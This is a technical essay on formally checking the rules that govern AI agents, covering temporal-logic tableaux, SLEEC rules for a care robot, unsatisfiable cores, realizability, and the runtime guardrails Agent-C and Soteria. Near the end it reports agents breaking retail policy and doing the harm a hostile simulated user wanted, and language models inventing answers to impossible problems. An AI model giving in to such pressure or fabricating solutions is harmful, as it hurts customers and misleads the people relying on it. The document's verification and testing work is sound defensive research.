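- **Prune:** reject the branch if the same set occurs for the third time, and the stretch from the second occurrence to the third fulfilled no promise that the stretch from the first to the second had not.

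Rejecting a branch at the second occurrence could be too early. Suppose an agent must keep issuing refunds and keep sending emails, but has to return to an idle state after each. Its first trip from idle and back issues a refund, which fulfils only one of the two promises. If the second trip sends an email, it fulfils the other promise, and the loop rule accepts the two trips together. If the second trip only issues another refund, it fulfils nothing new, and the prover rejects the branch.

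The search always ends. Every formula in the tableau comes from a list of at most 4n formulas, where n is the length of the original formula. There are therefore at most 2⁴ⁿ different sets of formulas, and any branch longer than that must repeat one.

An accepted loop gives a model, because an agent that repeats the loop forever fulfils every promise each time round. Pruning never loses all the models. Given a run that satisfies the formulas, we can follow it down the tableau, choosing sides that are true in the run. If this path reaches a pruned leaf, we jump back up to the second occurrence of the repeated set and continue from there, without going back in the run. The run fulfils each promise after finitely many moments, so these jumps eventually stop and the path ends at an accepted leaf.

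A promise concerns what the agent does, so a fair proof search does not ensure that it is fulfilled. In a temporal tableau without the prune rule, even a prover that fairly processes every formula at every moment could follow a branch on which the agent postpones a required email forever. That branch describes no model, unlike an infinite open branch in a fair first-order search. Reynolds notes that with the prune rule, the prover does not need a fair strategy for choosing among promises.

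Branches can still become long. In a demonstration program, one benchmark formula of length 277 took 239,000 steps and 113 seconds, with a branch 4,353 moments deep. *SAT Meets Tableaux for Linear Temporal Logic Satisfiability* (Geatti, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) describes BLACK, a program that avoids building the tree. BLACK gives a SAT solver a formula that encodes all branches up to a certain depth, and increases the depth until it has an answer. Because the encoding includes the prune rule, the program also stops when the rules are contradictory.

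### Writes and reads

Suppose an agent must check every write with a strictly later read, and must record every read with a strictly later write. It makes one call at a time:

G(write → X F read)

G(read → X F write)

G ¬(write ∧ read)

If the agent starts with a write, the tableau has this branch:

```
moment 0    write, ¬read    owes F read
moment 1    read, ¬write    owes F write
moment 2    write, ¬read    owes F read     same as moment 0: accept
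```

The three G formulas also carry over from each moment to the next. Moment 0 required a later read, and moment 1 contains one, so the loop rule applies. The model has two states, a write and a read, and the agent alternates between them forever.

No finite trace with a write satisfies these rules, because the last read or write would need another one after it. The tableau for finite traces gives the same result. The prover may end a trace only when no required event is still pending, and after the first write a read or a write is always pending. Every branch soon repeats a set of formulas. On finite traces the prover can then reject the branch immediately, because any satisfying trace built from it would still satisfy the rules with the repeated stretch removed. The rules therefore allow the agent to run forever, but they don't allow it to stop once it has written something.

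An engineer can check finite traces with a prover that handles only infinite runs. Artale and colleagues do this by adding a marker for the end of the trace, which is false at first, becomes true at some moment and then stays true. They translate the rules so that an event fulfils a promise only if it happens before the end.

If events are treated as objects, the same rules and a single write form an infinity axiom, which means they can be satisfied only in infinite models. A first-order tableau introduces a new constant for each read and write, so it never returns to an earlier position. A temporal tableau can detect that moment 2 repeats moment 0 because its sets of formulas don't name the moments.

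### Payments and approvals

The next two rules look backwards. One department requires an approval before every payment. Another approves a supplier only after an earlier payment has confirmed the bank details. If the agent has only one supplier, the rules are:

G(pay → Y O approve)

G(approve → Y O pay)

Y A means that there is a previous moment and A is true at it. O A ("once") means that A is true now or at some earlier moment. No run, finite or infinite, can contain a payment or an approval. If one did, there would be a first payment or approval, because only finitely many moments come before any given one, and nothing earlier could justify it.

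To detect the problem, the engineer adds F pay, which requires the agent to pay at some point. Geatti and colleagues extend Reynolds's tableau to past operators. The formula O A (A holds now or held earlier) splits into two branches, one with A and one with Y O A (O A held at the previous moment). Since the prover builds each branch forwards, it has to guess at every moment which formulas must hold there to satisfy the Y formulas at the next moment. It rejects a branch if Y A occurs at moment 0, or if Y A occurs at a later moment and the moment before it does not contain A.

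A payment at moment 0 fails because there is no earlier moment. A payment at moment 1 needs an approval at moment 0, which would need a payment before moment 0. Later payments fail in the same way, because the requirements lead back to moment 0. On the remaining branches, the agent keeps postponing the payment. These branches repeat without fulfilling F pay, so the prover prunes them and the tableau closes.

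Now take the first-order version. Its axioms make Before a strict linear order with a first event:

∀x ¬Before(x, x)

∀x ∀y ∀z ((Before(x, y) ∧ Before(y, z)) → Before(x, z))

∀x ∀y (x = y ∨ Before(x, y) ∨ Before(y, x))

∃f ∀x (x = f ∨ Before(f, x))

The rules and the added payment become:

∀x (Pay(x) → ∃y (Approve(y) ∧ Before(y, x)))

∀x (Approve(x) → ∃y (Pay(y) ∧ Before(y, x)))

∃x Pay(x)

These formulas have a model whose domain contains a first event f, followed by the negative integers in their usual order: f, …, −4, −3, −2, −1. Even numbers are payments, odd numbers are approvals, and f is neither. Each payment has an approval just before it and each approval a payment, so going back from −1 one event at a time never reaches f. Since the formulas have a model, no sound first-order prover can refute them.

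More axioms about the order don't help. An engineer could require every event to have an immediate successor, and every event except f to have an immediate predecessor. The natural numbers followed by a copy of the integers also satisfy these axioms, and the payments and approvals can alternate in the copy of the integers. Exactly the same first-order sentences about Before are true in this order as in the natural numbers alone.

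If the engineer adds the axiom "if there is a payment or an approval, there is a first one", a first-order tableau closes after a few steps. But the engineer has to know which events need such an axiom, as Elad and colleagues did when they required every output value to have an earliest round. The temporal tableau doesn't need such axioms, because its rules for moment 0 and for unfulfilled promises apply to every formula.

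The three kinds of check give different answers for the two examples:

| Rules | Finite traces | Infinite runs | First-order logic with an ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write–read, with a write | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | only infinite models |
| Payment–approval, with a payment | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | only infinite models |

First-order logic does not separate rules that an agent can follow forever from rules that it cannot follow at all.

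### Adding data

LTL has propositions but no objects or numbers, so it cannot compare a refund with a balance. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, replace the propositions with first-order formulas over theories such as integer arithmetic. A variable can have a different value at each moment, and a formula can refer to its next value. For an agent that pays refunds of $50, the rules might be:

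total = 0

G(next total = total + 50)

F(total = 200)

Here "next total" is weak, so the second formula requires nothing at the last moment.

The tableau splits formulas and steps forward as before. The prover also collects all the arithmetic on a branch in one formula, with a separate copy of each variable for each moment. After five moments, this formula contains total₀ = 0, total₁ = total₀ + 50 and so on up to total₄ = 200. An SMT solver checks whether the formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, the prover rejects the branch. If it is, and no requirements remain for later moments, the branch describes a trace that obeys the rules.

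BLACK also searches without building this tree. For each depth k, starting from zero, it uses an SMT solver to check whether any branch can reach that depth without a contradiction. If none can, the rules are unsatisfiable. Otherwise, it checks whether one of those branches can end there. If so, it returns the trace; if not, it increases k. As in Feng and colleagues' incremental method, a weaker problem is tested before a stricter one.

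Geatti and colleagues tested the program on 990 formulas from five patterns they designed themselves. Within a five-minute limit, it could count up to 2,590 one step at a time.

The method is a semi-decision procedure. If some finite trace obeys the rules, the program finds one, provided that the solver can decide the underlying theory. If no trace does, the program may run forever. For example, x cannot always be above 3 and eventually be below 2:

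G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2)

At every depth k the agent can postpone x < 2 once more, so BLACK keeps increasing k. Ordinary first-order proof search, by contrast, eventually refutes every unsatisfiable formula but may run forever on a satisfiable one. No program can decide every case, because two integer variables can store the two queue lengths of the workflows in the section on undecidability.

Reynolds's prune rule is not sound here, since two moments can have the same formulas but different variable values. An agent that counts to 200 repeats its formulas at every step and still makes progress. Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) therefore add a condition in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*. They summarise each branch by a history constraint, which describes the values the variables can have after the steps so far. The prover can reject a branch if its formulas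 repeat and all the values now possible were already possible at the earlier moment.

Suppose an agent must wait until a customer's balance x equals a threshold y. The balance starts below zero and never rises, while the threshold starts at 1 and keeps rising. After one step, the history constraint, which records what the earlier steps imply about the current values, is x < 0 and y > 1. If x and y are real numbers, the constraint is the same after two steps, so waiting longer can't make them equal and the prover stops. Stopping when the constraint repeats also lets the prover show that no run satisfies G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2), which requires x to be always above 3 and eventually below 2.

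The tableau is finite whenever the rules produce only finitely many different history constraints, for instance when no formula compares values from different moments, or when "next" and "eventually" are the only temporal operators. The prover can apply the new rule to any formulas without testing whether they belong to such a class. The 2023 paper proves these results but leaves implementation to future work.

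### Rules about many objects

In temporal logic modulo theories, a temporal operator may not stand inside a quantifier. An engineer can therefore follow one reservation through a run, but can't write a rule that begins "for every reservation r, always …". First-order temporal logic allows this. All moments share one domain, but a relation can hold of different objects at different moments. The short version of the cancellation rule becomes:

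∀r ¬(¬Clear(r) U Cancel(r))

This means that no reservation stays unchecked until its cancellation.

Full first-order temporal logic is even harder to decide than ordinary first-order logic, which it includes and which is already undecidable. Its formulas can describe a computation with unlimited memory and require it to return to a given step infinitely often. Whether or not a computation does this, there may be no finite proof of the answer. Degtyarev, Fisher and Konev note in *Monodic Temporal Resolution* that no procedure can list all the valid formulas, even when formulas are limited to two variables and one-place relations. A prover for the full logic would therefore miss some contradictions, however long it ran.

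The monodic fragment avoids this by allowing at most one free variable in any formula under a temporal operator. The cancellation rule is monodic, since it follows one reservation at a time. This rule about agents and tasks is not:

∀a ∀t G(Assigned(a, t) → F Reported(a, t))

The promise Reported(a, t) concerns two objects. The engineer could treat each assignment as an object and require a report on it, which takes one variable. But the engineer could not then state that an assignment keeps the same agent from one moment to the next, because that again needs two variables under "next".

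Monodic formulas have a complete proof procedure, but adding equality or function symbols generally makes one impossible. To guarantee that a check ends, the non-temporal part must also be restricted, for example to two variables or to guarded formulas, according to *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems*. Artale and colleagues prove that satisfiability for the two-variable monodic fragment is ExpSpace-complete, on both finite traces and infinite runs. If a finite trace satisfies such a formula, then so does one whose length is at most doubly exponential in the formula's length. With a fixed limit on the number of moments, the complexity falls to NExpTime. *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025) proves a decidability result for finite runs in which new objects can appear, and for names that can refer to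 different objects at different times, such as "the current account holder".

A prover called TeMP handles monodic formulas, but high complexity makes it difficult to use for larger applications. A simpler option is to fix the number of objects. If there are at most ten reservations, an engineer can replace Cancel(r) with ten propositions, one for each reservation, and use an ordinary LTL tableau, which still allows runs of any length.

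## Questions a satisfiability check can answer about a rule set

An engineer learns almost nothing from a proof that rules such as the deletion policy are satisfiable, because an agent that never calls a tool breaks no prohibition and, if no customer makes a request, fulfils every duty that depends on one.

To get a useful answer, the engineer adds a formula that excludes the uninteresting models. For the deletion policy, this formula could be "some request is on hold". By adding other formulas, the engineer can check whether a rule is redundant, whether the rules prevent something the company wants, and whether they allow something it doesn't want.

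### Curtain rules for a care robot

Feng and colleagues worked out a set of these additions for N-Check, their method for checking the rules of care robots and similar systems. The rules are written in SLEEC, a language close to English whose name stands for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2024) uses a linguistic analysis of such rules to justify translating them into classical logic.

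Each rule has the form "when something happens, then do something within a time limit". An "unless" clause cancels the duty in certain circumstances, and an "otherwise" clause gives a fallback for a missed deadline. A condition such as "the user is dressed" depends on a measure, a value the robot can read at any time. LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that implements N-Check, tests the rules with the incremental bounded search described in the section on finite models.

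Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with rules like these, which they use in separate examples and not as a single policy:

| Rule | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | a dressed user asks for open curtains | open them within 30 minutes |
| C2 | a dressed user asks for open curtains | signal at once that they will open |
| C3 | the robot gives this signal | open the curtains within 20 minutes |
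| C4 | any user asks for open curtains | do not open them for 40 minutes |
| C5 | the user falls | call support within 10 minutes |
| C6 | the robot calls support | leave the user within 15 minutes |
| C7 | the robot calls support | open the curtains within 40 minutes |
| C8 | a dressed user asks for open curtains | do not open them for 30 minutes |

As a first-order formula, C1 is:

∀c ((Ask(c) ∧ Dressed(c)) → ∃o (Open(o) ∧ time(c) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(c) + 30))

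Because every SLEEC rule starts with "when", a trace without events satisfies all of them. Any set of SLEEC rules would therefore pass a plain satisfiability check, including C1 and C4 together.

### Five queries

| Defect | Formulas to test together | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | all the rules, plus an event that triggers rule r | a refutation |
| Redundancy | all the rules except r, plus a violation of r | a refutation |
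| Over-restriction | all the rules, plus a wanted behaviour | a refutation |
| Insufficiency | all the rules, plus an unwanted behaviour | a model |
| Situational conflict | a trace that has broken no rule so far, but ends with r triggered and its response impossible | a model |

C1 and C4 show a vacuous conflict. The engineer adds "a dressed user asks for open curtains" to the rules. C1 then requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes and C4 forbids this for 40 minutes, so no model exists. Whenever C1 is triggered, the robot has to break a rule. An undressed user can trigger C4 without causing a conflict, because the robot can obey both rules by leaving the curtains closed. The engineer therefore has to run the query for each rule separately.

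To test whether C1 is redundant given C2 and C3, the engineer replaces C1 with a violation of it, in which a dressed user asks and the robot doesn't open the curtains within 30 minutes. C2 requires an immediate signal and C3 requires the curtains to be open within 20 minutes of that signal, so again no model exists, and C1 is redundant. If C3 allowed 40 minutes, C1 would not be redundant, because there would be a model in which the robot opens the curtains after 35 minutes. A redundant rule does no harm at first, but somebody may later change one version of the requirement and forget the other.

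Suppose the robot should stay with users for at least 30 minutes after a fall. Under C5 it calls support by minute 10, and under C6 it leaves no more than 15 minutes after the call. It is therefore gone by minute 25, so the two rules together are too restrictive to allow a 30-minute stay.

To check whether a rule set is insufficient, an engineer adds a behaviour the rules should forbid, and a model shows that they allow it. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) says in prose that the robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should not open them. C1 cancels the duty to open the curtains when the user is undressed, but doesn't replace it with a duty to keep them closed. If the engineer adds "the robot opens the curtains while the user is undressed", the solver finds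 a trace in which an undressed user asks and the robot opens them. A rule against opening them when an undressed user asks would still leave gaps, since the robot could open them unasked, or the user could undress after asking.

The kind of answer affects how far an engineer can trust a check that finds no defects. A fair prover detects the first three defects unless some infinite structure satisfies the query, while a bounded search can miss an unwanted behaviour that needs a longer trace than the bound allows. Detecting insufficiency or over-restriction also depends on someone having thought of the behaviour and written it down.

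### Conflicts that depend on the situation

The deletion rules D1 and D2 have no vacuous conflict, because they clash only for a request on hold. Feng and colleagues call such a clash a situational conflict, and VeriSpec looks for the same kind.

C7 and C8 conflict in a situation that develops over time. Suppose the robot calls support at minute 0 and has not opened the curtains by minute 10, when a dressed user asks it to open them. C7 requires the robot to open the curtains by minute 40, but C8 forbids opening them from minute 10 to minute 40. At minute 10 the robot has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking one.

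This is harder to express as a satisfiability query, because the program has to find a trace so far for which every continuation fails. A satisfiability check looks for a single structure and cannot directly test all continuations. N-Check instead describes the state of each obligation at the end of the trace so far. An obligation is active from the event that triggers it until the robot fulfils or breaks it. It is forced if the robot has no permissible alternative, such as an "otherwise" clause. It is blocked if a forced obligation rules it out for all the remaining time. In the curtain example, neither rule has an alternative, so both obligations are forced and each blocks the other.

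N-Check writes these definitions as formulas and searches for a trace that has broken no rule but ends with a triggered rule whose response is blocked. Any such trace is a real situational conflict. The search can miss conflicts that depend on something the robot must do later. For example, if the user asks at the moment the robot calls support, C8 forbids opening the curtains until minute 30, which leaves ten minutes for C7. Two further rules could require the robot to start dressing the user within 20 minutes of a support call and to keep the curtains closed for an hour once dressing begins. The conflict would then be inevitable, although nothing blocks C7 at minute 0. Feng and colleagues call such conflicts transitive and leave them to future work.

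### Which defects to fix first

A defect in the rule set can make other queries give misleading answers. While C1 and C4 are both in the policy, no trace that obeys the rules contains a request from a dressed user. Any other rule about these requests then appears redundant, so an engineer might delete a useful one such as "greet the user". An unwanted behaviour that starts with such a request also appears impossible, but it may become possible once the engineer removes C4.

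Feng, Marsso and colleagues therefore recommend fixing vacuous conflicts first and situational conflicts next. Over-restriction and insufficiency follow, and redundancies come last.

A satisfiability check can miss a conflict when the rule set lacks background facts. Suppose that a low battery requires a robot both to mute its notifications and to send the user a warning. People see the problem immediately, but a solver treats the two actions as unrelated symbols and finds no conflict. One method uses a language model to suggest relations between events, such as "these two cannot happen at the same time". A program then removes suggestions that contradict each other, and people who know the system review the rest.

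### What N-Check found

The nine case studies by Feng and colleagues included a dressing robot and a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. Eight people wrote the 233 rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They first reviewed the rules by hand. The developers of N-Check then ran the tool with the rule writers, who decided which of the reported problems were genuine.

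| Defect | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

A plain satisfiability check would have found none of these. In more than half, the rules allowed something harmful, and the most common repair was to add a rule. The manual review probably explains why there were no vacuous conflicts. Situational conflicts are harder to spot by eye. Each involved two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three measures, out of the 20 to 33 that the system could read. The tool analysed each system in less than a minute.

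The rule writers had to discuss some of the decisions, such as whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. They traced the six spurious reports to descriptions of unwanted behaviour that were too general.

The published totals do not agree. The genuine problems in the results add up to 68, but the abstract gives 62. A second list in the same paper, which shows how the rule writers repaired the problems, has 63, with four fewer for a car that gives way to emergency vehicles and one fewer for the dressing robot. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a study with the same number of rules but report only 40 problems. Neither paper explains these differences. The 38 insufficiencies and two over-restrictions add up to 40, so the later paper may have left out conflicts and redundancies, but it gives no breakdown to confirm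 this. The figure of 62 may come from subtracting the six spurious reports from 68, although the 68 already excludes them.

Whichever total is right, the study shows that the queries find problems that careful readers miss. It gives little evidence of how many problems remain, because nobody had a complete list to compare with. The rule writers also co-wrote the paper, although they had no part in developing the tool. In the later paper *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) also check whether a software design conforms to SLEEC rules, using a dressing robot as their example.

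### Finding the rules responsible

When a query has no model, the engineer needs to know which rules cause the contradiction. The engineer can find them from a closed tableau if the prover records which original formula each line came from. The original formulas used in the tableau form an unsatisfiable core, because the same tableau would close without the others.

The core may still contain more than it needs to. Suppose the deletion policy has three further rules:

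- **D3:** Every request comes from a business customer or a private customer.
- **D4:** The agent deletes no record of a business customer with an open dispute.
- **D5:** The agent logs every deletion.

To refute these rules together with a request on hold, a prover might split the tableau with D3, then close the business branch with D4 and the private branch with D2. This proof doesn't use D5, so the core consists of the situation and D1 to D4. But D3 and D4 are unnecessary, because D2 covers both kinds of customer.

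Deletion filtering removes such formulas. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, describes the procedure, in which a program leaves out one formula at a time and checks whether the rest are still contradictory. If they are, it drops the formula for good. Otherwise it puts the formula back. Here the program keeps the request on hold throughout and tests the four rules in order:

| Rule left out | Rules that remain | Result | Decision |
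|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | D2, D3, D4 | a model in which the agent deletes nothing | keep D1 |
| D2 | D1, D3, D4 | a model in which the agent deletes a private customer's record | keep D2 |
| D3 | D1, D2, D4 | no model | drop D3 |
| D4 | D1, D2 | no model | drop D4 |

The result is minimal, because leaving out either D1 or D2 makes the remaining formulas satisfiable. The program doesn't need to test D1 again after dropping D3 and D4. The rules without D1 already had a model, which still satisfies those that remain after more rules are removed. The procedure therefore needs at most one satisfiability check for each rule.

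A rule set may have several minimal cores, and some may be larger than others. If a sixth rule, D6, protects private customers with open disputes just as D4 protects business customers, then D1, D3, D4 and D6 also form a minimal core. A program that starts by testing D2 will drop it and report these four rules. If an engineer then relaxes D4, the conflict between D1 and D2 remains, so it is important to repeat the check after every repair.

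For unrestricted first-order rules, a single check may also run forever, because leaving out a rule can produce a set with only infinite models. The program can stop such a check and keep the rule. The resulting core is still contradictory but may not be minimal.

Feng, Marsso and Chechik (2024), in *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects*, avoid testing every rule by working backwards through the proof. Their program starts from the final contradiction and keeps only the steps it depends on, back to the original rules. This reduced one proof, for a phone app for patients with chronic lung disease, from 699 steps to 34. They do not claim that the resulting cores are minimal. The method can also identify which parts of a rule contribute to a conflict, such as its deadline but not one of its conditions.

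To diagnose a situational conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC first finds a model that describes the situation. It then adds the situation to the rules as a set of facts, which makes the combination unsatisfiable, and extracts the rules responsible from the proof. For the deletion policy, it would report the request on hold and the rules D1 and D2.

### Whether the diagnosis helps

Kolyakov and colleagues found that the tool's early reports contained too much information. A report on a situational conflict listed the value of every measure at every moment, although most were irrelevant to the conflict. Their new version shows only the measures that occur in the conflicting rules. When it reports an insufficiency, it also lists existing rules that mention the events involved.

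A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one situational conflict and one insufficiency with each of the two versions. All four were faster with the new version, and the average time fell by about half.

The study is too small to show how much of this improvement came from the diagnosis. The new version also completes rule text automatically, which saves time by itself. Each participant worked on different problems in the two versions, and individual speeds varied widely. On one of the conflicts, the doctor was faster with the old version than the philosopher and the engineer were with the new one. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which pair started with the old version, so practice may have affected the comparison in either direction. The list of related rules helped when it was short but was much less useful when it had nine entries.

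Other tools use language models to explain a diagnosis or act on it. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding* (2025) uses a language model to explain conflicts between SLEEC rules in ordinary English. Sarkar instead gives the core to the language model that wrote the formulas, so that it can determine whether it misinterpreted the problem or the problem has no solution. In one example, a model had translated a staff roster into contradictory constraints. The core contained seven of them, and the model identified that it had made the requirement for the last day too strict.

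Sarkar's benchmark has 77 problems, 14 of which have no solution. The weaker of two language models invented solutions to 79% of the impossible problems when given only the solver's error message, and to 7% when given a minimal core. The stronger model invented none with either kind of feedback.

### Realizability

A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace obeys it, but that trace may depend on users acting in ways that let the agent comply. The strongest question is whether the specification is realizable, meaning that the agent has a strategy that guarantees it will obey the rules whatever its users and tools do. A strategy determines the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far.

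To test realizability, an engineer must first decide which facts the agent controls and which others control. In the deletion policy, customers and the company determine which deletion requests exist and which records are on hold, and the agent determines which records it deletes. A customer can cause the conflict by asking to delete a held record, so the policy is satisfiable but unrealizable. If the company's website rejects deletion requests during a dispute, the same rules become realizable, because the agent can carry out every request it receives.

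A situational conflict does not always make a specification unrealizable. For example, if the rules are C5, C7 and C8 and users ask for open curtains at most once an hour, N-Check would still report the conflict in which the robot has called support, has not opened the curtains, and then gets a request. But the robot can avoid that situation by opening the curtains as soon as C8 allows after it calls support. C8 can delay this by at most 30 minutes, and C7 allows 40.

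Without the assumption, the rules are unrealizable. A dressed user could ask every 20 minutes, and C8 would then always forbid opening the curtains. If the user then falls, C5 requires the robot to call support, and C7 requires it to open the curtains even though C8 forbids it.

Rules can also be unrealizable because the agent would have to predict the future. Suppose it must send a reminder on Monday if and only if the customer will miss a payment on Tuesday. Whatever the customer does, one choice is correct, but the agent must choose before the customer acts. This isn't a situational conflict, since either choice on Monday can still turn out to be right.

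An engineer can look for some of these problems with ordinary satisfiability checks by adding possible situations to the rules one at a time. If a situation contradicts the rules and the users can bring it about whatever the agent does, the specification is unrealizable. A specification can pass these checks and still be unrealizable, as the reminder example shows.

A program can always decide realizability for LTL, the temporal logic from the previous section, but this takes more computation than deciding satisfiability. Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. For unrestricted first-order rules, realizability is undecidable. If users and tools can do nothing that affects the rules, realizability is the same question as satisfiability.

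Strategy logic extends LTL with quantifiers over strategies, so it can express realizability directly:

∃x ∀y (agent, x) (user, y) rules

This means that the agent has a strategy x such that, for every strategy y of the user, the resulting run obeys the rules. Satisfiability is undecidable for full Strategy Logic. In *Satisfiability in Strategy Logic Can Be Easier than Model Checking*, Acar, Benerecetti and Mogavero (2019) prove that it is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL, for a flat fragment in which strategy quantifiers may not appear inside temporal operators.

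This does not make realizability easy, because a satisfiability solver can choose the environment. A formula of strategy logic is satisfiable if it is true in some game, where a game determines what each participant can do in each state. A solver could satisfy the deletion policy by choosing a game in which customers can't request the deletion of held records. The engineer has to specify the game in advance to find out whether the agent can obey the rules in a particular environment. Acar and colleagues note that this problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even for the flat fragment.

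The engineer can exclude some convenient games by adding a formula, as in the other queries. The formula could require that a customer has a strategy that, whatever the agent does, leads to a deletion request during a dispute that never closes. The deletion policy then becomes unsatisfiable, and the formulas stay within the flat fragment. But the fragment cannot express that a customer may make any request at any moment, because that would put a strategy quantifier inside "always".

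## Checking a learned agent against its specification

To prove that an agent always obeys its rules, an engineer would have to write axioms that describe the agent's behaviour and derive the rules from them. This is possible for a small program, but a language model computes every word from billions of numerical weights, and a formula describing that computation exactly would be far too large for any prover in the earlier sections. Current systems therefore check something simpler, such as the trace an agent produces, a plan it writes, or the tools it can call.

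### Finished and unfinished traces

A finished trace is a finite structure, so a program can evaluate a rule by trying every event for each quantifier. A rule with three nested quantifiers over a trace of 100 events requires checking at most a million combinations. The evaluation always ends if the program can compute the basic predicates, so a word such as "harmful" first needs a test that a computer can run.

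While the agent is still running, a rule can be false of the trace so far without being broken. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens. Just after it opens a file, the trace contains no event that closes it, so the rule is false. A monitor that blocked every call that made the rule false would never let the agent open a file.

The monitor must determine whether some continuation of the trace makes all the rules true. This is a satisfiability problem in which the recorded events are fixed and the solver searches for the rest. If the trace is empty, the problem is whether the rules have a finite model. No program can solve this problem for every set of unrestricted first-order rules.

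Some rules, such as the requirement to check for flown flights before cancelling a reservation, don't need this search because nothing the agent does later can repair a violation. For these rules, a monitor only has to add the proposed call to the trace and evaluate the formula.

### Asking whether a trace can be completed

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, checks satisfiability before every tool call. It gives the SMT solver Z3 the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call. Z3 may extend the trace with finitely many further events. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", at least one such extension obeys every rule, and Agent-C allows the call. For example, under a rule that every opened file must be closed, the agent may open a file because Z3 can add the event that closes it.

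When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker and queries Z3 again. Z3 can no longer add tool calls, so if a file is still open, the formulas are unsatisfiable and the session ends with an error. The proof that Agent-C enforces its rules covers only complete sessions that end without this error.

Z3 has two minutes for each query, and Agent-C accepts a call only if the result is "satisfiable". A timeout therefore blocks the call, which can prevent a useful action but can't allow a violation.

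After a rejection, the language model tries again. If its weights are open, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and make the same choice less likely. With a closed model, Agent-C has to request a whole new response. After a fixed number of failures, the agent receives an error message instead of a tool result.

A "satisfiable" result does not guarantee that the agent can finish without breaking a rule, because Z3's solution includes values for the tool results and customer approvals as well as the agent's later calls. Suppose one rule requires a refund after every return, and another allows a refund only after the customer has confirmed the payment method. Agent-C lets the agent process the return because both rules can be satisfied if the customer later confirms. If the customer refuses, the agent can't obey both rules. To rule this out, Agent-C would have to check realizability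 at every step.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and on 34 tasks in which a simulated user tries to make the agent break the policy. The share of all 199 tasks without a violation rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models.

The averages combine two kinds of task with very different results. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks with a hostile user. In 5 of those 17, it did the harm the user wanted. With Agent-C, neither model caused such harm in any task.

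Agent-C also increased the share of ordinary tasks that the two models completed without a violation, by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. However, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds with an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor that blocks a call doesn't necessarily show the agent what to do instead. In Soteria, He and colleagues therefore have the language model write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a flowchart in which each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results determine the next step. One example plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if that was at most 24 hours ago. The plan breaks the cancellation rule because it never checks whether any of the flights have already flown.

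The program verifier Dafny detects this mistake before any tool runs. It receives the plan, the rules and the tools' contracts, and follows every path through the flowchart while keeping a log of the calls. At the end of each path, it must prove that the log obeys every rule. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. Dafny must also prove that each call meets the tool's precondition and that the plan can't get stuck.

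If Dafny verifies a plan, every path through it obeys the rules, as long as the tools' results satisfy their contracts. The proof covers only the plan's behaviour. It is feasible because Soteria doesn't allow loops in a plan, so each plan has finitely many paths.

A failed proof may mean that the plan is wrong or that Dafny ran out of time. Either way, the language model revises the plan up to eight times. If none of the revisions passes, Soteria uses the plan for which Dafny proved the most. With ready-made plans for standard procedures, such as a cancellation or a refund, Dafny verified a plan in 65 of 68 cases, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

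The language model may still depart from the plan, so a monitor evaluates the rules before each call and blocks any call that would break one. The monitor doesn't need a solver, because it only checks recorded events and the proposed call. It checks duties such as reading a file back after writing it when the task ends. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

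He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models, and no run broke any of the formulas. They compared it with an agent without a guardrail and with three other guardrail systems. None of these alternatives obeyed the rules in more than 93% of the tasks on any benchmark. The table shows the results for two of the models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

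| Language model | Benchmark | Success, best other system | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | τ²-bench airline | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | τ²-bench retail | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 | $0.154 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Toolathlon | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 | $0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench airline | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
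| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |

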